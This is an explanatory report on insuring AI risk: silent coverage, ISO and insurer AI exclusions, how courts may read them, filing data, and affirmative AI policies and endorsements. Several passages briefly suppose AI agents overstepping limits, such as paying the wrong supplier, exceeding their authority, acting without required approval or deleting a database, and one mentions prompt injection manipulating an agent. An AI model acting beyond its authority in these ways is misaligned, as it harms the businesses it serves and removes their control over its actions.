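Leung and colleagues tried to map the market in May 2026. They listed 55 threats, from hallucination to deepfake fraud, and 26 insurance items: 14 AI products and endorsements, six existing types of policy, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Three people independently coded every pairing of a threat with an item, using language models to help find and check evidence, and then discussed their disagreements. The results for the 1,430 pairings were as follows.

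| Position | Pairings | Share of all pairings | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not applicable, or no public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The study's 52.7% figure counts pairings of a threat with a product, so it doesn't mean that insurers cover 52.7% of AI threats. Hallucination alone accounts for eight affirmative pairings because eight products advertise cover for it. More than half of the 26 items were AI products or endorsements, which raises the affirmative share. Many of the threats are attacks, which can cause losses without any generative AI error.

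The coders worked from product pages, regulatory filings and trade press, not from signed policies. If an insurer's product page named hallucination, they counted hallucination as affirmatively covered. Leung and colleagues accept that the affirmative count is therefore an upper bound, and that it would be substantially lower if based on actual policy wordings. The silent count is also imprecise, because the coders marked a pairing silent where a single trade-press report was the only evidence, and nine of the 127 silent pairings come from exclusions that analysts expected but for which no filed wording was public. The six existing types of policy don't include CGL. The study includes exclusions that insurers can add to CGL, but doesn't test what an ordinary CGL policy covers without them.

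Trout and colleagues give a much larger figure for silent coverage. They write that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026, but they give no method. They cite the broker Aon's *AI Fact Sheet 2026*, which they list as accessed on 31 December 2025, before the month the figure describes. The fact sheet is also hardly independent support, because two of their co-authors, Kevin Kalinich and Jesus Gonzalez, work for Aon and are the contacts for the previous edition, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in 2025* (2025).

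Estimating such a percentage requires choosing a measure of exposure, such as policy limits or expected losses, and finding out which policyholders use agents. Yet in the same passage, Trout and colleagues quote a remark that portfolio managers don't know their exposure to AI because they aren't asking and have no data. The figure is probably best read as an informed guess. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* repeats it but applies it to all AI-related risks, not just agents.

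The idea behind the figure, that most exposure is silent, may still be right. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND studied the forms that US insurers file with state regulators. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that they found some insurers exclude AI and others cover it, but the largest group does neither. They inferred the size of that group by elimination, and their finding is about the number of insurers, not the amount at risk. Romanosky is one of Trout's co-authors, so the two reports aren't entirely independent.

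### Why silence troubles both sides

A policyholder may not learn whether it is covered until it has a loss. If an AI agent pays $200,000 to the wrong supplier and the money can't be recovered, the cyber insurer may say that nobody broke in, the crime insurer that nobody stole anything, and the E&O insurer that the business wasn't serving a client. Each could be right about its own policy. Fenwick calls this gap risk. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* points out that one AI event can also trigger several policies at once. The policyholder is then better off, but the insurers may argue over who pays first.

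Insurers have a pricing problem because they base many of today's premiums on losses caused by people and older software. Trout and colleagues worry that AI agents will cause higher average losses, or more extreme ones, than the methods they replace. If agents make fewer costly mistakes than staff do, insurers would benefit from policies that don't mention AI, but they would struggle to know this because AI claims are scattered across several kinds of policy. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) adds that the unmodelled risk is concentrated around a few model providers.

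There is some evidence that underwriters are too relaxed about AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys had different respondents, though, and a business can manage its chatbot adequately without a mature system for governing agents.

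In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect worries about insuring AI liability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that several kinds of silent liability insurance already cover it, and that the market will meet the remaining need as it did for earlier kinds of liability. They also recommend considering each category of liability separately, which seems right. Their optimism seems most justified for bodily injury or a professional's bad advice, and least justified for a customer's financial loss at a business like Air Canada.

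Insurers could end the uncertainty by excluding AI, as many did with silent cyber risk, but AI may be harder to separate from the rest of a business. A cyberattack is usually an identifiable event, but Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* points out that AI output becomes part of a firm's own conduct, such as the advice it gives and its hiring decisions. If most of a law firm's briefs pass through an AI tool, a policy that excludes everything connected with AI would exclude much of the work that the firm bought E&O cover for.

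## What do the new AI exclusions take away?

Many of the AI exclusions that US insurers have filed since 2025 follow standard forms from ISO, which belongs to the data company Verisk. ISO wrote the forms for general liability policies and restricted them to generative AI. It submitted them to state regulators in July 2025 with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Circular Tracker* (2025), and PropertyCasualty360 lists the final copies under 5 August. The forms are optional, so an insurer can attach one to a software company's policy and leave it off a bakery's.

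### The three ISO forms

| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | CGL | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Products and completed operations insurance covers harm from goods a business has sold or work it has finished. CG 35 08 changes only policies that provide this cover separately. A builder usually has it within an ordinary CGL policy, where CG 40 47 would remove it for losses arising from generative AI.

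CG 40 47 would have made no difference to Air Canada, because a CGL policy would not have covered Moffatt's lost money anyway. The forms matter more to a business whose chatbot defames a rival, or whose AI output contributes to a physical accident. *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, by the law firm Cohen Seglias, gives a flawed structural calculation and a hallucinated building specification as examples.

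ISO may not regard this as a cut in cover. PropertyCasualty360, which printed the forms in full, comments that ISO's liability products were never designed with generative AI in mind and that the exclusions clarify this intent. But it adds that attaching one will generally reduce coverage, because nothing excluded the risk before. Whether the exclusions clarify cover or reduce it matters for older policies. Most CGL policies cover injury that happens during the policy year, even if the claim arrives much later, so a claim over a 2024 advertisement falls under the 2024 policy. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, from a law firm that represents policyholders, notes that courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that earlier policies were broader.

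### What counts as generative AI

Verisk took its definition from government sources and the association of US state insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big “I”, the trade body for independent insurance agents. The definition starts with a "machine-based learning system or model", which leaves out software that only follows rules a programmer wrote, such as a chatbot with a fixed menu of answers. Air Canada's chatbot may have been of this kind. The next words, "trained on data", add little, since a learning system has to learn from something.

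The definition's key phrase, "with the ability to create content or responses", concerns what a system can do, not what it did in the case at hand. A large language model that a firm uses only to sort invoices therefore meets the definition, because it could still write a poem. "Responses" is also wider than "content". An insurer could argue that it covers a fraud detector that has learned from past payments and responds to each new one with a score. The policyholder would reply that the defined term is *generative* AI, and that the examples in the definition (text, images, audio, video and code) are all things a system generates. But the list is expressly open-ended, so the examples don't settle the point.

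Neither the definition nor the exclusion specifies whose AI must be involved. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the exclusion may apply when the AI belongs to a vendor or consultant. A builder could therefore lose cover because an engineer it hired used a chatbot, possibly without telling anyone.

### "Arising out of"

The exclusion applies only to harm arising out of "generative artificial intelligence", defined as a system or model. This is odd if taken literally, because people are harmed by what a model produces and how somebody uses it. A court will presumably read the phrase to include output and use, though the drafters could easily have stated this explicitly.

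"Arising" requires some causal connection. The phrase does not include "solely", "directly" or "mainly", so AI need not be the only or largest cause. Courts in many US states read "arising out of" broadly and ask little more than whether the injury would have happened without the excluded thing. Others require a closer connection, particularly when the words appear in an exclusion. Gallagher takes the cautious view that the form may apply when AI is one contributing factor, even if staff reviewed and approved the work. Policyholder Pulse says courts can read such phrases broadly but have refused to let a remote connection defeat a claim.

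The same ISO filing includes an assault and battery exclusion that expressly applies to an employer's negligence in hiring, training and supervising the person responsible. The AI forms have no such list, so a business could argue that they don't exclude a claim for negligent supervision. The argument is fair but may not succeed, since a broad reading of "arising out of" would exclude that claim too. The AI forms also lack a clause, common in property insurance, that makes an exclusion apply whatever else contributed to the loss.

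### Broader wordings from Berkley and Hamilton

The insurer W. R. Berkley calls its AI exclusion "absolute" and intends it for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies (the last covers people who manage employee benefit plans). The exclusion removes coverage for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*.

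Berkley's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That goes beyond generative AI and probably includes spam filters and satnavs. The wording is close to the definition in the EU's AI Act, but omits the Act's references to autonomy and adaptiveness. A wide definition causes fewer problems in the Act, which puts most of its duties on a smaller group of high-risk systems, than in Berkley's exclusion, which applies to every system that fits the definition.

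The exclusion then lists examples, including promises or representations "made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent", as in *Moffatt*. If Air Canada had held an E&O policy broad enough to cover its chatbot's answer, this clause would almost certainly have removed that cover. Another example is failure to notice that somebody else's content came from AI, which could exclude a claim against an accountant who relied on a client's AI-forged invoice. The second half of the exclusion deals with what a company has said about AI, so it would also remove cover for many investor suits over exaggerated claims.

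Hamilton Insurance Group's exclusion applies to fewer kinds of AI than Berkley's, but it requires a weaker connection between the AI and the claim. According to Policyholder Pulse, the exclusion applies only to generative AI that responds to user prompts, and it names ChatGPT, Bard (renamed Gemini in 2024), Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. It removes claims "in any way involving" the use of these tools, and a claim can involve a tool that did nothing to cause the loss.

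### An edited advertisement

Suppose a firm that installs boilers asks an AI tool to write an advertisement comparing the firm with a competitor. An employee changes the headline, cuts half the text and adds prices. The published version falsely states that the competitor recalled its boilers after a fire, and the competitor sues for libel. Without an AI exclusion, the firm's commercial general liability (CGL) policy would cover the claim unless the firm knew the statement was false.

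If the policy has an AI exclusion, coverage depends largely on how the recall got into the text. The table gives likely outcomes, though no court has decided such a case. Berkley's exclusion isn't meant for CGL policies, so its row is for a case in which a marketing agency wrote the advertisement for the firm and claims on its own E&O policy.

| Wording | AI invented the recall and the employee missed it | AI mentioned customer complaints and the employee turned them into a recall | The employee wrote the recall and AI only corrected the grammar |
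|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Probably no cover | Open to dispute | Probably covered |
| CG 40 48 | Probably no cover | Open to dispute | Probably covered |
| CG 35 08 | No cover for libel, with or without the form | Same | Same |
| Hamilton's words in a CGL policy | Probably no cover | Probably no cover | Probably no cover |
| Berkley's exclusion in an agency's E&O policy | Probably no cover | Probably no cover | Open to dispute |

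CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 produce the same results because both exclude personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. In the version where AI invented the recall, the employee's failure to check it was also a cause, but the falsehood still originated in the model's output, so human review probably won't make the claim covered.

The hardest case is the one in which an employee exaggerated the AI's sentence about customer complaints. A court that asks only whether the injury would have happened without the AI draft might side with the insurer, because the employee would have had no sentence to exaggerate. A court that looks for the origin of the false statement would trace it to the employee. Where AI corrected only the grammar, the libel would have appeared anyway, so the causal link that the ISO forms require is missing. Hamilton's wording, "in any way involving", doesn't obviously require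 a causal link.

The effect of an exclusion may depend as much on what the insurer can prove as on what the exclusion covers. The competitor has no reason to mention AI in its complaint, and in most states an insurer decides whether to defend a suit by comparing the complaint with the policy. The boiler firm's insurer would therefore probably have to start by paying for the defence, and might learn about the AI draft only when the lawyers exchange documents. It would then have to show which words came from the model, which could be difficult if nobody kept the drafts. Berkley's wording reduces this problem because it also applies to *alleged* use of AI. The exclusion might therefore apply even if the competitor's lawyer only guesses in the complaint that a chatbot wrote the advertisement.

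### How courts may read the exclusions

US courts resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favour, as in *Wynndalco*, and generally read exclusions narrowly. Policyholder Pulse adds that if any claim in a suit is potentially covered, the insurer generally has to defend the whole suit. If the competitor also alleged that the boiler firm's salesman had slandered it at a trade fair, the insurer would probably have to defend both allegations, even with CG 40 47 attached.

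Two 2026 rulings on other exclusions also went against insurers. In January, Delaware's top court held that Chubb and AIG had to cover a settlement with shareholders because they had failed to show that their exclusion applied (Bloomberg Government's *Chubb, AIG Lose Bid to Reverse M&A ‘Bump Up’ Insurance Ruling* (2026)). In April, a federal judge in California decided that silica exclusions did not unambiguously bar cover for claims by stoneworkers who blamed their illnesses on silica and other substances (Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Stone Companies Beat Insurers on Silica Exclusion* (2026)). The California case is the closer parallel, since an edited advertisement also mixes an excluded source with an ordinary one. But the judge was changing an earlier ruling, which suggests that the outcomes of mixed-cause cases are hard to predict.

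States differ on whether a policy covers a loss that has both a covered and an excluded cause, and some look to the dominant cause. Policyholder Pulse says that courts have found coverage where the injury could have happened independently of the excluded conduct. That reasoning would help the boiler firm if its employee had seen the same false recall story in a newspaper. English law is harder on policyholders. If two causes contribute about equally and the policy excludes one of them, the insurer generally doesn't have to pay.

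No court appears to have ruled on a generative AI exclusion yet. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July that there was no bellwether case and that she expected the first disputes to involve E&O and D&O policies. In December, Lyons (2026) still described the coverage disputes as yet to come in *Arising Out of AI*.

### Filing, approval and use

The states regulate insurance in the US. Admitted insurers, which a state has licensed, file their policy forms with that state's insurance department. Some states require approval before an insurer can use a form. Others let the insurer use it once it is filed, or treat it as approved if the department doesn't respond within a set period. In California that period is 60 days, but according to the consultancy Milliman, virtually all filings there take longer and the department asks insurers to waive the deadline. Surplus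 lines insurers, which mostly take risks that admitted insurers decline, generally don't need approval for their forms.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI from general liability policies. The figure has been widely repeated, including in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. That article names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland as the states with the most approvals, but doesn't give the number of requests.

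Insuraviews, a company that sells data on insurance filings, found an approval rate of only about 41% for forms that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Regulators had disapproved less than 1%, and well over half the filings had neither result, presumably because many were still waiting. Among filings that regulators had either approved or disapproved, the approval rate was about 98%. Insuraviews's figure may not conflict with The Information's, which may include older filings that had more time to reach a decision.

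Insuraviews concludes that regulators see the exclusions as a standard tool for managing risk. That conclusion may be too strong for states that let forms through without close review. When regulators did object, it was because an exclusion was too broad, defined generative AI poorly or not at all, removed the insurer's duty to defend, or conflicted with new state AI laws.

A larger count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that the company found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 (58%) were in force. The records came from the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. The total counts records, not policies. An insurer that files one form in all 50 jurisdictions creates 50 records, so about 82 forms filed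 that widely could produce the total. The records also don't show how many customers have lost cover.

Filing is also concentrated among a few insurers. Seven account for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions in Insuraviews' data, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone for almost 28%. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which relays a Financial Times report, also names AIG, Great American and Berkley among the large insurers that have filed. But an insurer may file a form just to have it available, as Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Her company plans to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk. In July Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

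Insurers seem to be adopting the ISO exclusions more slowly than some early forecasts predicted. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, and his firm sells the cover that businesses would then need. RAND later found that the largest group of insurers neither excludes nor expressly covers AI, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction. Cohen Seglias expects quick adoption because ISO forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies. An ISO exclusion could therefore spread widely, but an insurer can use the basic form for years without ever attaching the optional exclusion.

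About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in Insuraviews' data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim exhausts the policy underneath. A business can therefore have AI cover in its main policy and none above it. If the boiler firm lost its libel case and owed $3 million, a $1 million CGL policy with no exclusion would pay its full limit. If the umbrella policy above it had the exclusion, the firm might have to pay the other $2 million itself.

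### London and Australia

*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation by a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft to a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association, includes an absolute exclusion in almost the same words as Berkley's. Such wording is therefore being discussed in London, though the presentation doesn't show that any Lloyd's insurer uses it. The presentation also collects definitions of AI that would produce very different exclusions. A UK legal taskforce called AI "a technology that is autonomous", which would probably leave out the boiler firm's writing tool. Guidance for judges covers any computer system that does tasks normally needing human intelligence, a definition that could include a calculator.

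In Australia, the law firm Lander & Rogers says in Insurance News' *Silent alarm* (2026) that insurers are moving to control their exposure. The firm warns that exclusions may defeat claims over defamation by AI content, errors in AI-driven decisions, and losses caused by an autonomous system rather than an employee. In Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, Darryl Smith of Clyde & Co is more cautious, and expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how many insurers will adopt the exclusions.

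### Are the exclusions too broad?

Insurers mainly argue that they never charged for this risk. Lam told Insurance Journal that an insurer has to be willing to accept an exposure for the premium it collects, and that without exclusions underwriters might decline to insure a customer at all. AIG told regulators in Illinois that generative AI is a far-reaching technology and that claims are likely to increase.

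Insurers also worry about many losses at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. The ISO form CG 40 47 might leave this loss covered, because a system that only sorts good parts from bad creates no content, unless "pass" counts as a response. Yet the form would remove cover for the boiler advertisement, a single mistake by a single firm. An exclusion for failures of a shared upstream model would come closer to the losses that insurers fear most.

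Brokers and policyholders' lawyers object that AI is becoming too ordinary to exclude. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, says there has been very little claims activity so far. His colleague Nick Studer says that where AI is an extension of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" to a loss. Marsh acts for insurance buyers, so its view is unsurprising, but the edited advertisement suggests that Studer has a point. Doyle's remark about claims helps his side less, because insurers also cite the shortage of claims to explain why they can't price the risk.

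Harrington argues in *AI Exclusions* that Berkley's wording would make a policy useless if "a computer or computers" replaced "artificial intelligence". Buyers may not know what they have lost. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, raises the question of whether a policyholder or its insurer can tell which of the policyholder's automated systems meet the definition of AI. Fenwick adds that revised definitions and application questions can also reduce cover, even without a clause labelled as an AI exclusion.

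Insurers can reply that the ISO forms are optional and limited to generative AI, and that a buyer who dislikes one can try another insurer. McMullin expects competition to make some insurers hesitate to exclude AI losses and lead others to charge more instead. But shopping around is harder for a small contractor with no risk manager, and Trades Coverage found no separate policy in the admitted market that would replace the coverage contractors lose.

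Courts sometimes refuse to apply an exclusion so broad that it makes the promised cover illusory. Policyholder Pulse says this argument could be especially strong for technology companies. The argument seems much stronger against Berkley's absolute exclusion than against ISO's CG 40 47, because Berkley's could leave a software firm's E&O policy covering almost nothing, whereas a shop with ISO's would still have cover when a customer slips on a wet floor.

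Businesses can try to negotiate narrower exclusions. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) suggests deleting phrases such as "arising out of" and adding exceptions for incidental use, negligence, bodily injury and several other things. Insurers will probably resist an exception for negligence, because AI claims usually allege negligence and the exception would remove most of the exclusion's effect. They may be more willing to accept an exception for incidental use, which would protect the boiler firm if AI had only corrected the grammar, but probably not if AI had invented the recall. Insuraviews' presenters expect some insurers to keep blanket exclusions and others to restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and the insurer can audit.

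## Which policies now cover AI errors expressly?

Some insurers and MGAs now sell affirmative coverage, in which the insurer expressly agrees to pay for AI errors. These policies follow three main designs, and the same error can trigger one but not another.

| | Performance guarantee | Standalone liability policy | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual buyer | An AI vendor, or a deployer with a measurable task | Vendors and deployers | A business that already has the main policy |
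| Trigger | The system misses an agreed measure | Usually a claim by someone else | Depends on the main policy |
| What it pays | Losses that the guarantee promises to make good | Damages, settlements and defence costs | Similar losses to the main policy, often up to a sublimit |
| Often left out | Errors within the agreed rate, attacks, outages | The policyholder's own losses | Losses of a kind that the main policy doesn't cover |

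### Performance guarantees

The German reinsurer Munich Re sold its first guarantee in 2018, for a fraud detection model, and now sells a range of AI cover called aiSure. In the version for vendors, a company promises its customers that its AI will meet a certain standard, and Munich Re pays their losses if it doesn't. Munich Re's white paper *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a model that must catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. The version for deployers covers their own losses. For example, a car manufacturer that uses AI to inspect finished cars can insure against losses if the error rate exceeds an agreed level.

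According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this cover requires no legal liability, so nobody has to show the vendor was careless. That makes it useful to vendors whose E&O policies exclude contractual promises.

The insurer Mosaic began selling a version to AI vendors in February 2026, with up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars of cover (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Each policy states its own threshold. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples from Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting. A valuation model might have to come within 10% of a property's sale price, and a fraud detector might have to catch 98% of fraudulent transactions.

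One bad valuation can miss the 10% target, but one missed fraud doesn't show that a detector has fallen below 98%. Suppose a developer guarantees that an airline's chatbot will answer 98% of fare questions correctly each month, and customers ask 50,000 questions. The chatbot could give 1,000 wrong answers a month without triggering the guarantee, and the one Moffatt received could have been among them. If accuracy fell to 95%, there would be 2,500 wrong answers and the guarantee would pay. The contract would have to specify whether it paid for all 2,500 or only for the 1,500 above the permitted number.

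Deciding which answers were wrong is harder for generative AI than for fraud detection, because many questions have no single correct answer. In Munich Re's white paper, a guarantee therefore covers one specified task, limits what users can ask about, and defines in advance what counts as a hallucination. The insurer pays only if the system's performance falls below the threshold and damage results.

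The white paper also addresses products that vendors build on another company's model. If that model gets worse, or Munich Re expects it to, Munich Re can pause the guarantee, change the threshold or charge more. These terms are understandable, since the vendor doesn't control its supplier's updates. But a pause could leave customers without cover for the decline in quality they were worried about.

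Performance guarantees have a longer history than most AI insurance, but much of that history involves systems whose errors are easier to count than a chatbot's. Nearly all the clients on Munich Re's *aiSure* page, for example, use AI to predict or classify things such as loan defaults, cyberattacks and earthquakes.

Armilla AI, a Canadian MGA and Lloyd's coverholder, sells a similar product as a warranty. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) names the business that buys the AI model as the policyholder and caps recovery at the model's annual cost. This makes the warranty closer to a money-back guarantee than to insurance against harm the model might cause. It costs 3% to 5% of the subscription, plus $10,000 to $20,000 for an assessment of the model, which several customers of the same vendor can share. A business that pays $100,000 a year for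 a chatbot would pay $3,000 to $5,000 for the warranty and could recover at most $100,000.

The term sheet excludes cyberattacks, outages and use outside the vendor's terms of service. It also excludes failures that result from changes the vendor makes to the model that affect its performance. That could remove a lot of cover for a product that its vendor updates every few weeks. Armilla's terms may have changed since 2024. Armilla AI's *AI Insurance* (2026) describes a current version that funds whatever remedy the vendor's contract promises the customer.

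### Standalone liability policies

Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025, and Armilla AI (2026) announced in January that it had raised the maximum limit to $25 million per organisation. *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, Armilla AI's current product page, lists Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex as the insurers behind the policy. It covers third-party claims over financial loss from wrong outputs, defamation, leaks of confidential information, mistakes by agents and property damage. It also covers some regulatory investigations and fines.

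One of the page's illustrative claims closely resembles *Moffatt* on a larger scale. A retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer doesn't offer, customers bring a class action for the refunds, and Armilla's policy pays the settlement and agreed defence costs above the deductible. This would improve on the many E&O policies that exclude such refunds.

Armilla's US$25 million limit applies to all of an organisation's AI models together, and the limit for any one model is US$5 million. If Air Canada had owed 50,000 customers the C$650.88 in damages that Moffatt won, it would have owed about C$32.5 million. Because one chatbot would have caused all of those losses, Armilla's policy would have paid at most US$5 million.

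It is less clear what triggers the policy. Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* ties most of the covered claims to "underperformance" and gives hallucinations as an example, which suggests that one bad answer is enough. But in another illustrative claim on the product page, the policy sets a minimum order accuracy for a purchasing agent and pays out when the agent falls below it. If a policy set a similar minimum for a chatbot, the insurer might refuse a claim over one wrong answer because the chatbot's overall accuracy still met the minimum. A buyer should probably ask for wording that rules this out.

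Armilla's descriptions of the policy also differ. *AI Insurance* lists copyright infringement in generated content, but the product page doesn't mention it. The January announcement calls the policy "all risks" and says it now extends to traditional general liability cover, but its list of losses omits bodily injury. None of the descriptions includes the policyholder's own losses, so a business whose agent deleted its database would probably recover nothing for the data. The product page lists no exclusions and says coverage depends on the issued wording.

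The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) concentrates on AI agents. It offers a technical standard, audits against that standard, and insurance for vendors and their customers (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company with a live policy based on the standard. AIUC advertises cover for losses of up to $50 million, the highest figure among these products. At its launch in 2025, AIUC said only that "the world's most trusted insurers" backed the policies, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

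Testudo designed its policy around the new exclusions. A spokesman told American Banker (*Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*) that the cover aligns with Verisk's exclusion because companies want "zero gaps". If the policy matched the exclusion exactly, it would cover the boiler firm's libel but not Air Canada's liability for Moffatt's purely financial loss. FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m* describes cover that sounds wider, for third-party claims arising from AI-generated outputs, including legal costs and damages.

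| Product | Highest advertised limit | Insurers behind it |
|---|---|---|
| aiSure through Mosaic | 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars | Mosaic, with Munich Re |
| Armilla's liability policy | $25 million per organisation, $5 million per model | Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex |
| AIUC | $50 million | Not named at launch |
| Testudo | $9.25 million per policyholder | Apollo, Atrium and QBE |

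These are the most that each seller offers, and a typical customer may buy much less.

The newest policy, which the insurer Cowbell launched in November 2026, is for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* that it covers both first-party and third-party losses from an "AI Incident". Few other policies clearly cover first-party losses, which are the policyholder's own. The definition of an AI Incident includes model drift and cases where an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output.

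Cowbell's policy seems to suit a business whose AI agent pays $200,000 to the wrong supplier, a loss that cyber, crime and E&O insurers could each decline. It also covers manipulation of the agent by an outsider, so the business wouldn't have to establish whether a prompt injection was an attack or an error. Cowbell sells the policy as surplus lines cover, so state regulators generally won't have approved the wording.

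### Endorsements to existing policies

An endorsement to an existing policy takes less effort to buy, because the insurer already knows the business. Leung and colleagues list several. AXA XL introduced a generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy in October 2024, and the cyber insurer Coalition has included AI wording in its base policy since 2025. The London insurers CFC and Tokio Marine Kiln have extended their cover for the cost of intellectual property disputes to AI. Google Cloud's insurance programme for its customers gained an AI endorsement in May 2025, but Leung and colleagues found that the insurers' public material did not name any specific AI threats the endorsement covered.

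What an endorsement covers depends heavily on the policy it is attached to. A cyber endorsement might cover an attack on a company's chatbot but not the chatbot's own mistakes, and an intellectual property endorsement does not cover losses from giving a customer the wrong refund rules. Leung and colleagues count 41 of their 55 threats as covered by Coalition's endorsement and 30 as covered by Armilla's liability policy. Many of the 55 threats are attacks, so the higher count doesn't mean that Coalition's endorsement covers errors better.

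Jia and colleagues say that endorsements also typically come with sublimits or conditions. A business with a $5 million cyber policy might, for example, have only $250,000 of cover for AI errors. An AI claim may also leave less of the main limit for a ransomware attack later in the year.

HSB, a specialty insurer owned by Munich Re, has designed an addition to small firms' general business policies. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a business's use of AI, the same three kinds of harm as in ISO's CG 40 47. HSB doesn't sell the cover directly. At the March 2026 launch, HSB planned to add the cover to partner insurers' policies once regulators approved, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*.

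The boiler firm might want this cover. If its insurer attached CG 40 47 and also offered HSB's cover, the firm could get back its protection against the libel claim. The three kinds of cover would not help a small travel agency whose chatbot misstated a refund rule, because the customer would have lost only money.

Two of the three example claims on HSB's product page fit the ISO exclusion less well than HSB implies. In one, a cleaning robot hits a customer, and in the other, an AI-enabled system sets off a sprinkler. Neither machine obviously creates content, so an ordinary CGL policy might still cover both accidents even with the exclusion attached. HSB's cover would be more useful to a firm whose insurer used a broader exclusion.

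Shadow AI, the use of AI tools by staff without their employer's approval, is a common source of errors, but Leung and colleagues found no product that expressly covers it and several exclusions that remove cover for it. Insurers' reluctance is understandable, because an employer can't describe a system on an application form if it doesn't know that its staff use it. A business could therefore buy one of these policies for its official chatbot and still have no express cover for one its accountant uses without approval.

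### How Vanguard AI divides a loss

Buying AI cover can lead to new disputes, because it adds another insurer that can argue a different policy should pay. In February 2026 Chaucer and Armilla launched Vanguard AI, a package of policies with rules for dividing a loss between them. Chaucer's cyber and technology E&O cover pays for data breaches, ransomware, system outages and failures in technology services. Armilla's liability policy pays for losses from wrong outputs, underperformance or the actions of AI agents when no cyber event has occurred. If an incident involves more than one of these problems, the rules allocate the claim "by harm", according to Chaucer's announcement.

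Suppose an intruder breaks into an airline's systems, copies customer records and alters the fare data its chatbot uses. The chatbot then promises refunds the airline doesn't offer. Dealing with the stolen records costs $3 million, and settling the refund claims costs $1 million. If the airline had bought separate cyber and AI policies, the cyber insurer could blame the $1 million loss on the chatbot's answers, and the AI insurer could blame it on the break-in. The airline might have to sue one or both of them.

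Under Vanguard AI, the insurers would presumably divide the loss by type of harm, so the cyber policy would pay the $3 million and the AI policy the $1 million. The announcements don't give the rules, so the actual division could be different. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, says in Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) that the aim is to avoid debates after a loss about whether an AI failure belongs in cyber, technology E&O or "nowhere at all".

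The package also has separate limits of $10 million for cyber and at least $25 million for AI liability, so a large chatbot claim doesn't reduce the cover available for a ransomware attack. Chaucer provides the cyber cover and also backs Armilla's policy, so it should save less by pushing a loss from one policy to the other than an unrelated insurer would.

The rules can't bind an insurer outside the package, such as the airline's crime insurer. They may also be hard to apply to a company whose product is a chatbot, because a wrong answer is then both a failure in its technology services and an AI error. A sensible question for buyers of any AI policy, from Armilla AI's checklist for AI vendors, is whether the policy defines how to decide if AI caused a loss or lets the insurer decide when the claim arrives.

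### What businesses say they want

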